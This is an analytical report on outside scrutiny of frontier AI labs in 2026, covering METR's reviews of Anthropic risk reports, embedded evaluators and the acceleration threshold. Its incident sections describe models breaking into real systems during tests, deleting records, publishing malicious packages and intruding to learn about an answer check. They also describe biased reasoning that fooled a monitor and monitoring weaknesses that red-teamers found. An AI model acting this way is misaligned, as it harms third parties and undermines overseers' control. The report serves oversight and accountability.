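Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such a critical review to appear, but favourable reviews are not very reassuring if the company can block unfavourable ones. The policy's rules for a compulsory review give reviewers more freedom than METR had here. Jurkovic and colleagues expected future work to have different terms, because Anthropic had since announced that it would give some outside evaluators much closer access.

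### METR's November review of automated research

METR had much more access when it reviewed the August chapter on automated research. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models and its own estimates of its models' progress, and let them interview its researchers.

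In August, Anthropic argued that AI could not yet replace its research staff and had not yet doubled the pace of AI progress. Part of the evidence was a test based on problems its researchers had solved. Model 2 found the cause of 62.8% of them and Mythos 5 found the cause of 50.3%. Anthropic thought a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85%.

On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from July's models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold. Both can be true because Anthropic treats that threshold, a doubling of progress, as an early warning. Anthropic is most worried that advances in AI research will speed up further advances and, within a year, produce gains equivalent to a thousandfold or even ten-billionfold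 increase in computing power.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes the threshold of 2, so these figures alone don't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

Outsiders cannot check much of this work. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this made METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details could help competitors speed up, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable for technical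 details, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping them secret. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers therefore have to trust METR, which takes no money from AI companies. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered one co-author a job during the project, that the co-author declined it, and that METR's new rules would require someone in that position to step aside. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers with close family ties to its staff, but not those with friends there. METR also needs Anthropic's permission for access, which could make it reluctant to criticise the company, although its reviews in May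 and October show no obvious sign of this.

Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. An earlier version of the filing had warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, so METR's review may not have caused the change. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

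It is therefore unclear whether an external review is now required. The rule applies to reports that cover a model above the threshold, while Anthropic's announcement was about the company's overall progress. But elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic lists external review among its plans for after the threshold is met. The next risk report is due by mid-February 2027, and if Anthropic does not commission a review, it will have to explain why its announcement did not trigger one.

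### How long after release each review appeared

| Models and subject | Models released | Anthropic's report | METR's review | Time from release to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1: sabotage | May and August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 28 October 2025 | About 5 months for Opus 4 and 12 weeks for Opus 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6: sabotage | Early February 2026 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | About 5 weeks |
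| Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models: automated research | Early February 2026 for Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | About 3 months for Opus 4.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2: misalignment | June 2026 for Mythos 5; Model 2 is internal only | 14 August 2026 | 20 October 2026 | More than 4 months for Mythos 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2: automated research | As above | 14 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | Nearly 5 months for Mythos 5 |

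Anthropic used its Mythos-class models internally before releasing them. In a statement that appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei says the company had the models in February, four months before it made them generally available. He presents the delay as a costly precaution, since Anthropic used the time to strengthen its safeguards and give selected partners early access for cyber defence. Anthropic therefore had time for an outside review before general release.

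METR published its review of the Opus 4.6 report 29 days after the report appeared. Its reviews of the August report took 67 and 83 days. These reviews were not compulsory, so the policy's 30-day period did not apply, but they suggest that a thorough review may need more than 30 days. The November review was also part of a much larger project.

### What a review can achieve after release

Preparing for a review can uncover problems that the company missed. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. While collecting records for METR in August, it noticed a set that the search had left out and found a fourth case, the January incident, in that set. Anthropic might have missed this case without METR's request for records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)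 reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

These incidents are also relevant to the August argument. Mowshowitz asks how Anthropic can be sure it would notice a misaligned model when it had failed to notice Claude breaking into real systems. The incidents are a reason to doubt that Anthropic will quickly spot misbehaviour where it does not expect any. They do not directly refute Claim 5, though, because that claim is mainly about work inside Anthropic and the incidents took place in tests that an outside partner had built.

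Later reports can correct earlier ones. In August Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters, and it downgraded its own safety verdict from February. It also reported that some AI agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of risk reports but now values them because Anthropic revealed mistakes it did not have to disclose.

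Reviews may also improve the argument for the next model. In February, Anthropic's case on sabotage began with reasons to expect that its models behaved well, then presented its tests of their behaviour. METR criticised those tests in March. In August, Anthropic began with whether the models could hide misbehaviour, which the value of the tests depends on. METR's criticism may have prompted this change, although the incidents that summer gave Anthropic other reasons to rethink the argument.

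After a review, a company can still restrict a model, improve its monitoring or withdraw the model from use, but it can't undo a weapons attack or recover a model that has copied itself elsewhere. For dangers of that kind, METR's criticisms would have been most valuable before Anthropic started using Model 2 internally. Outsiders could have examined most of the argument in advance, since much of it concerned earlier models, Anthropic's monitoring and its testing methods. They would then have had to check only what was new about Model 2 before Anthropic decided whether to use it.

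## What outside evaluators see, and when

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports all appeared after the public or Anthropic's staff had started using the models. Other outsiders test a model before its launch, investigate a whole company, or work inside a developer's offices. None of these arrangements lets the outsider stop a release. The table compares them as they stood in late 2026.

| Form of scrutiny | What the outsider sees | When it happens | Freedom to publish |
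|---|---|---|---|
| Short test by a private evaluator | Usually just the model, over an internet connection | Shortly before launch | Companies have sometimes had to approve the report |
| Test by a government institute | The model, sometimes with its safeguards off | Before or after launch | The institute publishes its own results, often after launch |
| Company-wide investigation | The best internal models, and private information about how staff use and monitor them | Periodically, whether or not a launch is due | The company decides which of its secrets may appear |
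| Embedded evaluators | Staff, internal tools and documents | Continuously | The company cannot veto a report but can redact some kinds of information |

### Tests before launch

According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), most outside evaluators send requests to a model over the internet and never see the systems in which the company uses it. METR's *Updates* lists two such tests in 2026, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

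Outside evaluators may not get to test the version that the public will use. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tested GPT-4 before its launch in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* shows that ARC did not think it could reliably judge the launched model's risks without testing the final version and doing its own further training on it.

Government institutes also test some models before release, under voluntary agreements. In 2024 the British and American institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it, and published their joint report four weeks after the launch. The developer can use early results to fix problems, but the public doesn't see the results in time to object to the release.

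Even a thorough test of the final model does not cover what the company lets the model do internally. METR argued in January 2025 that tests before a public launch are therefore not enough.

### A pilot investigation of four companies

In its *Frontier Risk Report*, published on 19 May 2026, METR tried to examine internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. It looked at the danger that AI agents inside a company might start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

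Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each also provided private information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR collected some of this through a detailed questionnaire. It also tested public models and used the results of a separate exercise in which a METR employee tried to get past Anthropic's monitoring.

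METR grouped the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They did not have the means to make one robust enough to withstand strong security and monitoring. METR expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they kept a good deal of control:

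- A company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its private information, and METR would not tell the public.
- A company could remove or anonymise any private information about itself. METR mentioned this only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers cannot tell which of them had the weakest safeguards.

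METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not especially relevant. It admits that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions within it. METR stands by its conclusions and says that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to those conclusions.

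Companies could leave without public disclosure, which makes it harder to generalise from the result. Readers can see that four companies stayed to the end, but would not know if a fifth had joined and withdrawn because it disliked what METR was finding.

In its *June 2026 progress report*, METR argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for misalignment than assessments of one model at its public release. This is convincing for internal use, since the danger depends on the company's systems as well as the model and can change without a release. But a company could release a much more capable model between two assessments, so periodic assessments do not replace tests before release.

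### Working inside the company

An embedded evaluator has nearly the same access to a developer's staff and systems as an employee. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, identify METR's exercise at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first assessment of this kind. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. One could have let agents' activity escape monitoring. METR called it "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so an outsider testing only the model would probably have missed it.

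On 15 October Anthropic announced a permanent version of this arrangement. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| 2 | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can redact some kinds of information | No evaluator named |
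| 3 | Close to that of an employee | As in tier 2 | Six METR employees |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. It is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

The METR team has company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic staff may talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The team has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators may also work for its competitors, although it generally tries to share such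 details when the stakes justify it. Other METR researchers cannot see the team's work, even those working with Anthropic on something else.

METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can demand redactions only in categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

Anthropic compares the scheme to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. In comments collected by Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that large banks have teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. He thinks six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

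Six is not obviously too few by the standards of other industries. Charnock and colleagues note that America's nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. But a nuclear plant changes slowly, while an AI company's models and internal systems change all the time. The inspectors' employer also has legal powers that METR lacks. Anthropic admits that the comparison with banks is imperfect.

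### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer

OpenAI has given outsiders access for shorter periods. After one of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI agreed to two more visits. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and there were so many records that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact almost anything that was not already public.

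In October, METR reported on a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. Like the exercise at Anthropic, it uncovered several new weaknesses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also committed the company to giving independent evaluators access similar to that of its employees.

Google took part in the *Frontier Risk Report*, and its safety framework provides for outside evaluations "as appropriate". Charnock and colleagues list the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft among those who had committed to embedded assessments or supported them by September, but they do not list Google's leaders. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have since signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

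### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR's most detailed investigation of a single company was its study of research at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. It was separate from the work of the six embedded evaluators. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and what might slow it down.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it could see. Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and efficiency, staff surveys and internal documents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics agreed in advance that excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant information.

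METR based its estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because METR included newer, unreleased models, which outsiders normally cannot test.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the current speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of it to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. The interviews suggested that AI was mostly assisting researchers rather than replacing them. METR treated employees' estimates of their own productivity as very weak evidence, because staff gave them quickly and one person's speed-up does not translate directly into faster progress for the company.

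There are two reasons to doubt the main figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR judged overall that progress had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers cannot judge for themselves.

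### The threshold decision

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Zinner explains that a doubling counts only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic can declare the threshold met if it observes such a doubling or expects one.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
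| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report puts the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. |
| 26 October | Anthropic's first share-sale filing warns that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. |
| 2 November | A revised filing admits that this has already happened, and warns that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. |
| 5 November | METR publishes its study and its review of the August chapter on automated research. |
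| 9 November | The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives Anthropic's uncertain view that this model does not meet the threshold. |
| 10 November | Another revised filing announces that Anthropic has met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. |
| 19 November | Techkoll covers a Financial Times report that Anthropic has activated part of its policy. |

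Anthropic may well have known METR's findings when it wrote the warning of 2 November, even though METR's study was not yet public. METR had finished its work at the company four days earlier, and Anthropic had to read the study to redact it.

METR and Anthropic also disagreed less than headlines might suggest. METR calculated that the unredacted August report implied an acceleration of 1.97, just below the threshold. Most researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by mid-July.

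Anthropic has good reason to act on what it expects, because test scores lag behind the research that produces them, but outsiders cannot check its forecasts. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its redactions stopped METR from publishing forecasts for future models.

The financial press treated the announcement as a significant step. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short article written by AI, adds that the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. The practical consequences are less clear, and Anthropic wrote in its filing that it was still "evaluating the implications". For this threshold, its policy includes plans to record all critical AI development work, use AI to look for suspicious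 behaviour by both staff and models, and test more systematically for misalignment.

Meeting the threshold does not by itself force Anthropic to pause, because its promises to delay development also depend on its competitors. On the day METR published its study, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress and on new safety and security measures (ETV Bharat).

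### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026 and written by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, uses public records to examine 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were unfavourable results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks. Of those 211, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

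There was no public record of a specific and proportionate company response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly linked to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have acted on some of the findings in the 86%. The study can't distinguish a company that quietly fixes a problem, or announces a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator, from one that did nothing. Companies also have reasons to keep some fixes secret, since describing a fix can help an attacker find similar weaknesses. For example, Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious problems METR found in March, but outsiders know this only because the exercise became public.

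A reader who sees a worrying finding usually cannot find out whether the company dealt with it. By contrast, the operator of a British offshore platform has to record and consider its verifier's reservations.

### Who chooses, who pays and who may redact

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. A company that dislikes one evaluator's work can invite another next time, which gives evaluators a reason to soften their criticism. METR has admitted leaving out some unflattering claims, which suggests that this pressure is real, but its critical reviews of Anthropic show that METR does not always give in to it.

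Donors fund METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It takes no money from AI companies, but they give it free access to their models, including tokens (in effect, computing time). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR uses this access for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

Evaluators have also helped write a standard for their own work. METR staff contributed to AEF-1, which covers the independence, access and openness of outside evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

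Before the October announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic later became more open. The companies' concern is reasonable, because details of how a model learns can be essential for judging its risks and also valuable to a competitor. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

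Charnock and colleagues also describe a legal risk. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI company could face similar orders for documents it shares with evaluators. As long as assessments are voluntary, a company that allows them takes on legal and reputational risks that a more secretive competitor avoids.

These concerns justify some redactions, but how much a company withholds will depend partly on how broadly it interprets "commercially sensitive", one of the categories that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed. Anthropic cited commercial sensitivity when it redacted METR's study of its research, and similar redactions might still be possible under the new terms. METR could then complain publicly, but it could not reveal the redacted material.

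### GovAI's proposals

Charnock and colleagues want developers to start hosting embedded assessments now. These would cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and misalignment. Evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. If the company refused a request for information, it would have to tell the evaluators why.

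They recommend a continuous presence because a company's internal systems change too quickly for occasional visits. A company might also invite evaluators when it expects good results, or tidy up before a scheduled visit. Where a permanent team is not yet possible, they suggest regular reviews, with extra ones after a serious incident or a major change. They also discuss surprise inspections, which are common in food and drug manufacturing, but these are harder to arrange when evaluators first need security checks and company equipment.

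Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could correct errors and redact narrowly defined kinds of information, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The company would then publish which recommendations it accepted and report on its progress. This would fill much of the gap in public records that the Belfer Center study found. Casper worked on both papers, which may explain the overlap.

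To protect their independence, evaluators would disclose conflicts of interest and avoid significant commercial ties to the company. Charnock and colleagues also discuss rotating staff and making evaluators wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed, as some senior American bank examiners must for a year. But few people have the necessary expertise, and rotation would keep replacing those who know a company's systems best.

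A senior employee responsible for safety would have to deal with the findings, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body. Charnock and colleagues want the most serious concerns to go to a government body eventually, but they do not ask for evaluators to have a veto. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes requiring embedded evaluators by law. Until the law gives someone outside the company the power to intervene, the board can still approve a release even if an evaluator brings it a serious flaw found a week before launch.

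## What incidents reveal about earlier risk assessments

During 2026, models made by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. In the cases below, this happened while the companies were training or testing the models, not while people were using them as released products. An assessment written for a public release can easily leave out what a model might do during training and testing.

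### The Australian Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had asked the model about government spending on medicines for skin conditions and expected it to answer from published statistics. On 18 June the model broke into a statistics service run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

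OpenAI says it discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later (Stone, 2026, *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*). It took another 30 days to tell the Australian government, using an email address for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email after about a day and a half. The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it, according to documents released to parliament (Information Age, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

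OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened patients' records, but its account of the harm changed. In the September email, OpenAI said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. Its statement of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The model also ran commands and wrote files on the server. OpenAI apologised in the statement for both the intrusion and its own response.

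OpenAI never planned to release this model, so it would not have had a system card. The company's Preparedness Framework covers some internal models, but outsiders cannot see whether OpenAI assessed this one. The general danger was already public. According to The Decoder, METR had published a report a month earlier that documented dozens of cases of misbehaviour by AI agents inside four companies, including OpenAI. But METR was mainly asking whether agents could start running on their own inside a company, which is a different hazard from a model in training breaking into a stranger's website.

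A safety case for this training would probably have had to address that hazard, though this is a judgement made with hindsight. Its author would have had to describe a model without full safeguards doing research on other people's websites, which would have given a reviewer an obvious reason to ask what kept the model to the public pages. OpenAI might still have given a weak answer, and the reviewer might have accepted it.

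### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI looked for incidents like the Medicare one because several of its models had left a sealed test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, which it disclosed on 21 July. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), a digest of work on AI agents, reports that the incident involved ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. It also reports that the researchers from METR and Redwood who visited OpenAI analysed about 1,300 transcripts and found that the agents had broken in to learn about a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran.

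OpenAI had named this kind of hazard in its framework's rule on misalignment safeguards for models with High cyber abilities. According to the public account, OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but they were not running during the evaluations.

A safety case would therefore have had a good chance of exposing the gap. An author who relies on monitoring has to state where the monitoring operates, and a list of the places where OpenAI ran its models would have included evaluations. This is also a judgement. Staff would still have had to notice the gap, close it before July and respond to the alarm.

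### Claude in other companies' systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own cyber tests, where it eventually found four incidents. In each, Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra, had built all four tests. The table combines Anthropic's reports with details of the January incident from SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

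| Model | Disclosed | What it did to real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in January | 9 September | Gained administrator access to a machine, saw one person's personal information and changed system settings |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30 July | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, took several hundred rows of data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 30 July | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, then entered a security company's database |
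| Internal research model | 30 July | Broke into one company's application, then stopped |

The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found them on 24 July and contacted the affected organisations three days later. It could reach only two of the organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything.

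Anthropic's system cards had described milder versions of the behaviour. In one business test, Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices and then did so, despite having earlier called the practice unethical. But Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe. It had never tested a model in a cyber exercise that could not be solved within the permitted limits and that contained conflicting signs of whether the setting was real.

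That gap mattered because several models attacked real systems after the intended route had failed. Opus 4.7 and the internal model had trouble reaching their simulated targets. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the test gave it no way to stop. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every task can be solved before running it.

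Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company's security work also overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". From early April, the company had made a large effort to protect its systems and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It monitored some high-risk tests, but for most it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. It relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

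Whether a safety case would have had to address this depends on its scope. If it covered only the public release of Mythos 5, its author could reasonably have left out a partner's test computers. If it covered the model's whole life, the author would have had to claim that the tests had no internet connection and give evidence for it. A reviewer who asked to see that evidence might have found the fault, or might have taken the partner's word, as Anthropic did.

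A safety case that covered development would also have had to defend a choice Anthropic made in training. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible, and one without them. The version trained without the tasks scored slightly worse on tests of behaviour, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. After further experiments, the company is reasonably confident that leaving the tasks out was a mistake. The evidence at the time was unclear, so a reviewer might have approved the same choice, but an outsider reading about the finished model would not have known Anthropic had made it.

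Isolating the tests from the internet would not solve the whole problem. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

### What Anthropic's searches found

Anthropic's first search, of 141,006 test runs, missed the set of tests that contained the January incident. The company had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were too many for people to read quickly and it wanted to disclose any incidents soon.

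A wider search then covered about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as the earlier search, including records of training and of tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A scan picked out the 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic had not missed another incident of the same kind in those records. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour, because transcripts with no sign of internet access never reached the second stage. The reviewer was itself a Claude model, so it might share some of the faults it was looking for.

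The searches do not measure how likely a model is to do this. The three incidents from July involved six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. When Anthropic later built a simulated hacking exercise with similar conditions, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

The first figure is low partly because most runs did not put Claude in the situation that led to the attacks. The second is probably too high, because the AI system running the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour. When a model in that exercise concluded that its surroundings were fake, it was correct. Anthropic doesn't know how often users create similar conditions, so it can't estimate how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use.

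Counts of disclosed incidents are also a poor way to compare companies, because they depend on which companies look for incidents and publish what they find. A company that searches 481 million transcripts and publishes the results may look worse than one that never searches. OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki until Reuters reported it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. The head of an AI watchdog told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws would not have covered those events.

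### A second explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had attacked real systems because they mistook the systems for part of the exercise, and the most recent model stopped when it detected the error. The company said this gave it "cautious optimism".

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and blamed two faults in the models as well as the faulty set-up. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

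The main new evidence came from rerunning the models from different points in the incidents with altered information. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop in the real incident had seemed encouraging, but the model continued the attack in most reruns, so its earlier restraint may have been luck.

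The change in explanation matters for Anthropic's August risk report, which does not count honest mistakes as misalignment. By the report's definition, much of what happened counts as misalignment under the September explanation but would not under the July one.

Anthropic also checked whether a monitoring system from the August report would have caught the three July incidents. The monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's, so it would probably have missed the most worrying incident. Mythos 5's biased reasoning had misled the monitor too. The monitor is mainly meant to catch catastrophic sabotage, and a newer system that blocks actions as they happen reliably catches this behaviour. Still, a risk argument that counts the model's good behaviour and the monitoring as separate protections is weaker if one fault can undermine both. This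 was less of a concern for Jurkovic and colleagues' October review because they based their agreement mainly on the models' limited abilities.

### METR's investigation

Anthropic has asked METR to investigate all four incidents independently. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are much broader than those of the six-day visit to OpenAI. The Indian Express notes that the investigation is separate from METR's November study of how fast Anthropic's research is moving.

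METR wants investigations of serious incidents to establish what "motives" drove the model and how its training and deployment produced them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about how to investigate harmful model behaviour, points out that a model may do something bad for benign reasons. The motives matter because a simple fix may be enough for a confused model, but a model that is deliberately subverting its developer will look for a way around the fix.

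To judge whether Anthropic should have foreseen the incidents, METR would need to explain the model's behaviour and also find out what staff knew about the test environments and what they chose not to check. The agreement seems broad enough for METR to ask about this.

### David Robinson's account of OpenAI

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, including the system card for GPT-6 Astra. He resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company. In an essay quoted by Mowshowitz, he writes that AI companies are not being nearly careful enough.

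Robinson says that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on aircraft safety or preventing nuclear meltdowns. He wants AI companies to hire people from such fields and to run themselves like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. He also thinks that before companies build more capable models, they should have the new science needed to ensure those models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

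Joshua Achiam of OpenAI replied publicly, though not on the company's behalf. He called Robinson's main criticism "substantial and correct" and said the safety practices that worked for the models of 2025 were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents.

Robinson was in a good position to know how OpenAI wrote its safety reports, and he was criticising work he had led. His account is good evidence that the people around him lacked this kind of experience. But he may not have known everyone in a large company, and people who resign in protest are not representative of its staff. His account also cannot show that an engineer from a nuclear plant would have noticed that the monitors were off during OpenAI's evaluations. Anthropic's admission that it had relied on one layer of defence gives his argument some support.

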